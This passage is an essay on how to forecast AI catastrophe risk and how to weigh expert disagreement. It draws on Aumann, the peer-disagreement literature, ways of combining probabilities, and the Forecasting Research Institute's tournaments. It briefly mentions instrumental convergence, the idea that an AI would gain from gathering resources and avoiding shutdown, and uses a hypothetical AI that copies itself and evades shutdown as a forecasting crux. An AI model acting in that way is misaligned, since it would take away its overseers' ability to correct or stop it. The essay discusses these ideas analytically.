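Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject all forecasting. In 2024 they approved of forecasts about AI milestones, provided the milestone is meaningful. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they consider a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers.

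Measurement can't entirely replace prediction, though, because the designers of a warning system choose what to measure by thinking about what might happen next.

### Planning without a forecast

A government still needs a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that compromise won't produce one. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy would concentrate power and leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Making AI widely available would reduce those risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

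Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. Their main strategy is resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems should help whatever AI becomes. They also favour openly released models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these three measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course.

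Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) applies this approach to misuse. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. A would-be bioterrorist with an AI's advice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan think that withholding a dangerous capability delays its spread by a few months at most, because openly available models are only a few months behind the best ones.

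They expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, while the executive can impose a restriction alone. Their examples are encouraging but less relevant to a sharp takeoff.

An obvious reply is that people who decline to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose that releasing a powerful model openly would prevent one unit of harm if AI is a normal technology, and cause 50 units if it is on the way to an uncontrollable superintelligence. On average, release does more good than harm only if the chance of superintelligence is below about 2%. An official who approves the release for its expected benefits is treating the chance as lower than that, even without stating a number.

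Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the one and the 50 are guesses too, and that nobody can even be sure whether a policy will raise or lower the risk. They also think that restricting people for reasons those people could reasonably reject is wrong in a way that can't be calculated. These are good reasons to distrust the exact threshold, but the official still has to release the model or hold it back. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so being ready to change course is less useful here than elsewhere.

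Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on the 2024 essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk when forecasts are so unreliable.

### "Very uncertain" does not mean "safe"

The economist Tyler Cowen took the argument from uncertainty further in a 2023 blog post, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future. In his view, people who argue about it at length come to think the future is more predictable than it is, and they grow more pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than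 success. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that this amounts to saying nobody has any idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have almost no idea what would happen, and few would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions have never killed everyone, so the starting estimate should be very low. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a very high estimate, and Cowen gave no reason to prefer the first comparison. Perhaps he meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. By that reasoning, listing more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would lower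 the estimated danger. Or perhaps he meant that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander recalled that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies show that uncertainty about AI doesn't imply safety, but they don't support a high estimate. Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33% after thinking about it for a long time, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask how he reached that number. He also says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. This rule has the same problem he found with counting outcomes. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, since at most one can be true.

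Cowen's remark about destruction may still point to a real bias, much like the tendency to believe detailed stories. That bias would be a reason to lower some estimates, but not to treat the danger as zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid Cowen's mistake, since they want governments to prepare for dangers that nobody can predict. But a reader who remembers only that the probabilities are unreliable could easily make that mistake.

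### Belief and plausibility

Forecasters may be able to report uncertainty without reducing it to one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends two further measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance.

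Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a die. You have seen three of its six faces: one has a star and two are blank. You know of one star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Rolling the die involves chance, but the gap between belief and plausibility comes only from not knowing what is on the hidden faces. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe also comes mostly from missing knowledge rather than chance.

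For the die, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest chances consistent with the evidence, and they can settle some decisions. Suppose a star would cost you $100, so that your expected loss is between about $17 and $67. Full insurance is worth buying at $10 and not at $80, whatever the hidden faces show. At $40, the interval doesn't settle the decision. A cautious person might assume that every hidden face has a star and buy the insurance, while someone else might count only the known star and refuse, and both choices would be consistent with the evidence.

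The interval does show that it could be worth looking at more faces. If you look at two more and both have stars, the chance is at least 1/2 and you should pay the $40. If both are blank, the chance is at most 1/3 and you shouldn't.

Lohn applies the method to a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and a worried group gave it 25%. He shows that the two groups could, mathematically, have had equally strong evidence for catastrophe.

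| Possible position | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group, mostly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Worried group, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the groups disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. The last row describes people who think they know the odds, as they would for a fair die. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell the last two rows apart. Lohn doesn't claim that either group held these exact positions, and thinks the real groups probably differed in their evidence for catastrophe too. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

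The table depends on how Lohn converts evidence into probabilities. He divides the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it, and ignores the unknown part. Someone could instead split the unknown part equally between the two outcomes. The sceptics' probability would then be about 25% and the mostly ignorant worried group's about 50%, so the same evidence would produce a twofold disagreement instead of a 250-fold one.

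An interval for AI may also be too wide to use. One from 0.05% to 99.85% includes almost any threshold at which a government might act. The upper figure, the plausibility, is also easy to misread, because a claim that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 100% when there is no evidence against it. Lohn suggests that large plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but a figure that is large because of ignorance is a better reason to investigate than to ban anything.

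When experts conflict, belief and plausibility may not be bounds on the probability. Suppose two independent experts put catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and each counts the rest as evidence against it. One standard rule for combining their estimates puts both belief and plausibility at about 4%. Another rule, which treats their conflict as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the experts meant the rest as ignorance instead, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility 100%. Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that people have to guess at belief, plausibility and probability alike, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unsupported numbers applies to all three.

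### Finding the disagreement

Even a guess can be useful if it shows where two people disagree. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, argues that policy debates already depend on unstated forecasts. People who call for action on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom say how large they think it is. Once they do, others can say whether they themselves are more or less worried, and why. Karger would like to track beliefs about catastrophic risks the way surveys have tracked economists' inflation expectations since the 1960s. He admits that nobody yet knows how to get good estimates of very small probabilities.

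Suppose Carla puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and Dev puts it at 0.1%. They break their estimates into steps.

| Step | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people | 50% | 50% |
| If so, people lose control of it | 40% | 2% |
| If so, the result is a catastrophe | 50% | 10% |
| All three | 10% | 0.1% |

They agree on how capable AI will become. Most of the hundredfold gap comes from the second step, so they should talk about control. They can learn this even if all their numbers are poor.

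The numbers are comparable only if both people assume the same policies. Another commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. Dev may say 2% because he expects governments to regulate AI strictly. If so, his low figure is no argument against regulation, and Carla could accept it without changing her mind about what governments should do. To compare their forecasts, each would need to give one estimate with the regulation and another without it.

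Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose this use of numbers. They praised the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning and asked that forecasts come with an explanation of the process and evidence behind them. They object when an official cites the 10% as a reason to restrict AI but can't explain where Carla got her 40%.

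## How far disagreement should change your mind

After going through every argument together, Carla may still put the risk at 10% and Dev at 0.1%. Each then knows that a capable person has considered the same reasons and reached a very different figure. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether this is itself a reason to change one's mind. The most precise answer comes from a short proof about ideal reasoners.

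### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who update by Bayes' rule must have the same credence in a claim if two conditions hold. They must have a common prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. Their credences in the claim must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. They can have different information and don't have to reveal it.

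A card game adapted from one of Aumann's examples shows how this works. Someone draws a card from a set numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Fay learns whether it is in the lower pair or the upper pair, while Gus learns only whether it is a 4. Both know what kind of hint the other gets. The card is a 1. Fay knows only that it is a 1 or a 2, so her credence in the claim is 1/2. Gus knows only that it isn't a 4, so his is 1/3.

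Fay and Gus can each work out the other's credence, yet their credences differ. This is possible because their credences are not common knowledge. For all Gus knows, the card is a 3, in which case Fay couldn't tell whether he had seen a 4.

Gus then says "one third", which makes it common knowledge that the card isn't a 4. If it were a 3, Fay would now be sure that the claim was false, so when she says "one half", Gus learns that the card is a 1 or a 2 and raises his credence to 1/2. They now agree, though neither has mentioned a card.

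The general proof starts with the set of possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. Fay's private information divides this set into groups. Because her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every group, so the claim has probability q₁ in the whole set. The same reasoning about Gus gives q₂ for the whole set. With a common prior, the claim can have only one probability there, so q₁ = q₂.

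The common prior is the condition that most clearly fails in the AI dispute. Hanson and Yudkowsky knew the same history of technology and disagreed about what it made likely. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree. But he thought they might also suspect each other of systematic bias. That suspicion is common in the AI dispute. It also weakens the other condition, because people learn little from hearing a credence they don't trust.

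### Are lasting disagreements honest?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who both later joined the argument about AI, studied how much of this result carries over to real people. They report that most of the assumptions can be relaxed. People need not be perfect reasoners or completely sure of each other's opinions. For example, if they only slightly doubt each other's honesty, their credences should differ only slightly.

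"Are Disagreements Honest?" describes two witnesses who glimpse a speeding car. John says it is six years old, and Mary says three. Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be above three. If he made full use of the information in her answer, she couldn't predict whether his next estimate would be above or below hers. Most public disputes about AI fall well short of this ideal, since anyone can guess whether one side's next estimate will be higher or lower than the other's.

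The common prior is the assumption that can't be relaxed, so Cowen and Hanson ask where different priors come from. They suspect that people start out believing they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Such a belief, together with the accidents that shape first impressions, could produce endless disagreements. People also criticise others for favouring themselves without good reason, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. They mean that people break standards they apply to others, usually through self-deception rather than lying.

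Another argument concerns where priors come from. Suppose a woman read Yudkowsky's essays as a student and realises that, had she taken a course in growth economics instead, she would have started with a much lower estimate of the risk. If she came across one rather than the other by chance, and that chance was unrelated to how dangerous AI is, she has no reason to prefer the estimate she started with. She could reply that the essays taught her more about AI than the course would have. She may be right, but an economist would say the opposite, and she would need evidence for her claim from outside the essays.

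Cowen and Hanson's evidence about overconfidence is general, so it doesn't show that any particular dispute is dishonest or which side should change its mind. They also concede that people who learn the theory keep disagreeing. They thank Yudkowsky for comments on the paper, and four years later he and Hanson debated foom at length without settling it.

### Equal weight

Philosophers usually ask the narrower question of how you should respond when an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as good at judging the issue as you are, disagrees with you. Conciliationists think you should move towards your peer's credence. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a strict version, the equal weight view, on which you should give your peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

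Elga imagines that you watch a horse race with a friend who you think is as good a judge of races as you are. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. Elga says you should think that each of you is equally likely to be right.

Suppose instead that you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever the two of you disagreed. After a hundred independent disagreements, you would be almost certain that you had been right more often than she had, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to conclude this just from learning that her answers differed from yours, even if you really are the better judge.

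The equal weight view lets you favour your own answer when someone else's seems absurd, as when you calculate a $28 share of a modest dinner bill and your friend says $280. Elga explains that you should rely on what you would have expected before doing the sum, and you would have expected to be right if her answer seemed insane to you. But if she found your answer equally insane, and in past cases like this each of you had been wrong half the time, you should give both answers equal weight. Many people on each side of the AI dispute find the other side's estimates absurd, so that reaction doesn't help decide who is right.

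In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen sees disagreement as a chance to correct mistakes in how people respond to evidence. In one of his examples, two friends have split restaurant bills for years. When they disagreed and checked with a calculator, each was right equally often, so each should become less confident in their own answer the next time they disagree.

Christensen also proposed Independence, the principle that you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on a question when you judge how much someone else's opinion on it is worth. Otherwise you could argue that a claim is true, that the other person denies it, and that you can therefore ignore them. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's wording but endorses a revised principle.

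### Standing firm

On the steadfast view, a peer's disagreement often doesn't require you to change your credence. Thomas Kelly, its best-known defender, argues that averaging the two credences ignores evidence. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which in fact supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. The equal weight view would apparently put both at 50%. Kelly objects that this counts only their opinions. Those opinions balance each other, but the original evidence still supports 20%, so the total evidence should leave both people somewhere below 50%.

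His objection is even more persuasive when both people reason badly. If the same evidence led them to credences of 70% and 90%, they could both move to 80%, but it would be strange if moving there made 80% reasonable.

In earlier work, Kelly went further, holding that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, the more reasonable one is typically whoever evaluated it correctly. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. In its most extreme form, if the person at 20% evaluated the evidence correctly, they can stay there and only the other person has to move.

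Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, gives an example that shows what is wrong with that extreme form. Someone does a calculation in a sealed chamber, then learns that the air is thin enough to cause mental errors, which people in that state don't notice. He should lose confidence in his answer. That seems true even if he calculated correctly, because he can't tell from his own thinking whether he did.

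This example doesn't refute Kelly's claim about total evidence, but the claim is hard to use. Dev would say that the original evidence supports a low figure, so the total evidence should leave them both closer to his forecast, and Carla would argue the same way for a high figure. Because they disagree about what the original evidence supports, each could accept Kelly's theory and barely change their forecast.

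Some people defend standing firm by saying that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 that he used to think the question of whether it can was closely related to conciliationism, but now considers the two pretty much separate. Even if 0.1% and 10% are both reasonable responses to the evidence, Dev still has to ask which is likely to be more accurate.

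### Who counts as a peer

These theories give the clearest advice when people know who their peers are. In the restaurant example, checking past sums with a calculator would show how reliable each diner is. Nobody has a record of predicting whether superhuman AI will escape control, because no such AI has ever existed. Peers in the strict philosophical sense also have the same evidence and equal ability, which real people almost never do. King's *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer is Hard to Find* (2012) discusses the sceptical argument that people must suspend judgement whenever an acknowledged peer disagrees.

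People can look for substitutes for a track record, such as accurate short-range forecasts or technical knowledge of AI. But which substitute they choose depends on which method they trust. Someone who trusts the outside view will be impressed by a superforecaster who has studied many kinds of events, while someone who trusts causal models will prefer a researcher who understands how AI systems learn. So the two sides can disagree about who the experts are for the same reasons they disagree about the risk.

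Elga describes a similar problem in politics. Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and whether rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion if they disagree. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position.

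Elga argues that if Ann treated the whole cluster of questions as a single disagreement, she would have to set aside so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability. She then couldn't use the equal weight view to decide how far to change her mind.

Two people who disagree about AI risk may also disagree about whether intelligence is a single capacity, whether institutions will slow AI down, and what today's friendly chatbots reveal about future systems. Each can then expect the other to misjudge the risk. But without a neutral way to rate the other's judgment, neither has a neutral reason to rate their own higher.

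Elga's solution also depends on how views cluster. He accepts that people who share much of their outlook, and disagree only about a few closely linked issues, may have to give each other's conclusions significant weight. Christensen cites David Bourget, who analyzed a 2020 survey of philosophers and found no large clusters of views. A philosopher was likely to disagree with a randomly chosen colleague on roughly half of the hundred questions. If opinions about AI are similarly mixed, fewer people can dismiss an opponent as wrong about every related issue. For instance, Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on much about AI's dangers, so by Elga's standard their dispute over takeoff speed should probably change each man's mind more than a dispute with someone who shares none of their outlook.

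Christensen thinks people should also be less confident in their answers to controversial philosophical questions when nobody has yet disputed those answers, because philosophers so often turn out to be wrong. Forecasts about unprecedented technology may deserve similar caution. But deciding to be less confident doesn't settle which number a forecaster should choose. Someone who is 99.9% sure of either safety or doom from AI should choose a less extreme estimate, but it's unclear whether someone who puts the risk at 10% should raise or lower it.

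### Deference among writers on AI risk

People who write about AI risk have also debated this. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that an outsider can sometimes see that the experts are wrong, because institutions can get stuck in bad arrangements that no individual has an incentive to fix. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for far more deference. He thinks you should give your own conviction no more weight than any one peer's, and that in practice you should usually believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would support.

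Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, peers who have shared all their reasons for thinking a tree is or isn't an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows only this would choose 0.6, having no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since the right credence can't depend on which of them you are. If Adam then moved from 0.6 towards his own view of the leaves, he would count that view twice, because his 0.8 already includes it.

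The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If guesses scatter independently around the truth, averaging them divides the typical error by the square root of their number, so the average of a hundred guesses is about ten times as accurate as a single guess.

Lewis accepts that experts are sometimes biased or badly organised, but he argues that critics must show that they are better, not just that the experts are flawed. If political bias distorts economics, for example, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. He suggests that someone with a new argument should predict what experts would think after hearing it, and then show it to them. He compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time.

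A commenter defending the essay reduces Yudkowsky's position to the claims that experts fail in a reasonably large number of cases and that outsiders can reliably identify those cases. The commenter calls the book's main examples weak. One is a criticism of the Bank of Japan that Yudkowsky got from a recognised authority, and another is a medical treatment tried on one person. But the commenter credits the online community around Yudkowsky with "one big win", on AI. Another commenter, more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, thinks he and his circle have a very good record overall, and that this is evidence against modesty.

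Even one success matters when deciding how seriously to take early warnings about AI, though it can't show how often such warnings are right. Lewis admits that modest people are slow to accept a correct new idea, because they wait for others to accept it. That delay could be dangerous if a sharp takeoff leaves only one chance to get safety right. He suggests that people investigate their unusual ideas seriously while still believing those ideas are probably wrong.

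Modesty works best where there is a clear consensus. Lewis gives cold fusion a credence of about one in 100,000, largely because scientists reject it so firmly. For AI risk, a reader first has to choose between machine-learning researchers, economists, forecasters and people who study AI safety. Lewis recognises this difficulty and mentions that someone asking about space travel might have deferred to astronomers, who knew what acceleration a rocket needed but not whether anyone could produce it. Where a field is too divided for an outsider to tell which group is more reliable, he offers only "a counsel of despair". He thinks anyone who confidently picks a side will probably be wrong.

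Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers reject its strong form, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty, and Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, does much the same for conciliationism. Christensen doubts that such exceptions are consistent with the reasons for being modest. He describes a student who comes to suspect that modesty is irrational but remains modest because she expects it to make her beliefs more accurate. He doesn't think this defence works in general, but argues that even without it, believing in a way you consider irrational can sometimes be rational.

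### Counting one argument many times

Deference can corrupt the evidence that others rely on. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, who stays at 0.8. Charlie then makes his own estimate of 0.4. The average of the three independent estimates is 0.53. But if Charlie averages his estimate with the figures Adam and Beatrice now report, he gets 0.6, because Beatrice's new figure already includes half of Adam's.

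Lewis recommends distinguishing your credence "by my lights", which is based on your own assessment of the evidence, from one that takes account of what everyone else thinks. He suggests that you usually publish the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and rely on the second yourself. Readers of AI-risk forecasts rarely know which kind they are reading.

The same mistake can happen when many people learn one argument from the same source. Suppose Eve starts with a 1% credence in catastrophe and hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise her credence to about 3%. If she hears it from five people and treats each as an independent source, she multiplies her odds by 3 five times and ends at 71%.

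Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average of a hundred estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. (Five people who each checked the argument's steps without consulting the others would give Eve some extra evidence that the steps are sound, but they could all still have accepted the same false premise.)

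### What "the middle" means

Suppose two people regard each other as peers, have reasoned independently, and want to meet in the middle. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and the other at 20%. A sceptical group and a worried group gave these figures in a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10.1%. That is about half the worried person's estimate but about 84 times the sceptic's, so the sceptic may feel it is hardly a compromise.

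They could instead average on the scale of odds. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The geometric mean is the square root of the product:

√(1/832 × 1/4) ≈ 1/58

Odds of 1 to 58 equal a probability of 1.7%. Each person has now changed their odds by the same factor, about 14. Both methods give the two people equal weight, yet one result is six times the other.

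When two people have separate evidence, the best combined estimate may not lie between their individual estimates. In one of Aumann's examples, two people know nothing about how a coin is biased, and each privately tosses it once. Someone who sees heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and someone who sees tails gives it 1/3. If one sees heads and the other tails, they should agree on 1/2. But if both see heads, they should move to 3/4, which is higher than the 2/3 that each of them estimated alone.

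The table shows what happens if the two forecasters started from the same prior but have completely separate evidence. The formula multiplies their odds and divides by the prior odds, so the prior counts only once.

| Method | Combined estimate | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.1% | One of the two figures is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Both people misread the same evidence somewhat, and each is as likely to make the odds too high by some factor as too low |
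| Separate evidence, shared prior of 1% | 2.9% | Each has evidence the other lacks, and both started at 1% |
| Separate evidence, shared prior of 0.1% | 23% | The same, but both started at 0.1% |

The last figure is higher than either person's estimate because both would have found evidence that raised their credence. The last two rows are the least realistic for the AI dispute, because the two sides have mostly the same evidence and don't share a prior.

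The plain average and the geometric mean also differ in how they treat extreme opinions. If the sceptic said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the plain average would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. If a single forecaster said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said. In the plain average, one very high estimate can outweigh many low ones.

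On Elga's equal weight view, your credence in a claim after a disagreement should be the one you would have given it before thinking it through, if you had known which probabilities you and your peer would reach. Elga says this doesn't generally mean averaging the two probabilities. A weather forecaster could estimate that credence from past cases in which two colleagues differed by that much. There are no such cases for AI catastrophe, so the estimate depends on why the two people think they disagree.

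If the sceptic thinks the disagreement is about which of two pictures of AI is correct, a better guide is the plain average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance that each picture is right. As in the earlier example of two worldviews, giving the worried person's picture a 10% chance raises his estimate from about 0.12% to about 2.1%, a more than seventeenfold increase. If she gives his picture the same chance, her estimate falls only from 20% to 18%. To stay below 1%, he has to give her picture less than about a 4.4% chance. Before he accepts the larger change, he can reasonably ask why her picture deserves even a 10% chance, since otherwise anyone could move him by naming a higher number.

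## What happened when the two sides tried to resolve it

Theories of disagreement describe how people should respond to each other, but since 2022 several projects have recorded what happens when people spend days or months trying to settle a disagreement about AI risk.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the largest of these projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate short-range forecasts and persuasive explanations. They could not yet score the long-range forecasts, which ran to 2100, so participants also predicted what other participants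 would say.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

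In a 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, the organisers suggested that participants sought evidence for what they already believed. This is easier to do when no result will soon prove them wrong. The organisers pointed out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be.

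The first of these observations is weak evidence for their explanation. Someone who sincerely expects a sharp takeoff will also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. Overestimating other people's worry is a mistake, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. The lack of convergence also needs no special explanation if the two groups started with different priors, since Aumann's theorem applies only to people who share a prior.

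Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and had too many other questions to think about. Damien Laird, who wrote a review of the tournament, noticed that team discussion declined over the months. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, saw nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted he had forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them.

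### A smaller and more intensive attempt

FRI ran a second project in April and May 2023, designed partly to test these criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

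Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

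The two sides were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined that as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not have counted, though many people who worry about AI would also call that an existential catastrophe.

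| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so the sceptics as a group did not clearly become more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth now thought an AI takeover more likely to leave people alive, and the sixth gave no reason. The discussions may therefore explain only a small part of even the concerned group's five-point fall.

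The way FRI chose the sceptics may have made persuasion less likely. They had already taken part in a tournament full of arguments about AI and still put the risk below 1%.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they disagreed about the more distant future, or they disagreed about something more fundamental than AI.

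The researchers checked the first explanation by asking participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers mostly matched. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group attributed much the same arguments to them. The sceptics knew that their opponents were worried about rapid progress, reckless competition and the difficulty of giving AI the right aims. They also knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AIs with very different goals.

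But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics had missed a concerned participant's argument that human survival would also require many things to go right. Another, whom the report calls Teshi, thought the sceptics took survival as the default and asked what would have to happen for everyone to die, while Teshi's own side took extinction as the default and asked what survival would require.

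The survey was also less demanding than an ideological Turing test, because the researchers compared the lists themselves and did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, although 22 people who could give most of each other's arguments clearly had not just ignored them.

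### Measuring what would change a mind

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then forecast the most promising ones, almost all of which will have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked them by two measures.

Value of information measures how much the answer to a question would change one person's belief, on average. Suppose Carla's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that testers will find an AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030, and her credence would rise to 22% if they did. This determines what her credence should be if they don't, because her two possible future credences, weighted by their chances, have to average out to her present one:

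0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × x = 10%, so x = 6%

If Carla said she would stay at 10% when the testers found nothing, her expected future credence would be 13%, so she would have no good reason to wait for the result before becoming more worried.

So Carla has a 25% chance of moving up by 12 points and a 75% chance of moving down by 4. Rosenberg and colleagues don't simply average these movements, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They use a logarithmic measure instead. Their published figures match the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

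H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

Carla's entropy is now 0.141. It would be 0.229 at a credence of 22% and 0.099 at 6%, which gives a weighted average of 0.131. The crux's value of information is the difference between 0.141 and 0.131, about 0.010. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce her entropy to zero, so resolving the crux is worth about 7% as much to her as knowing the final answer.

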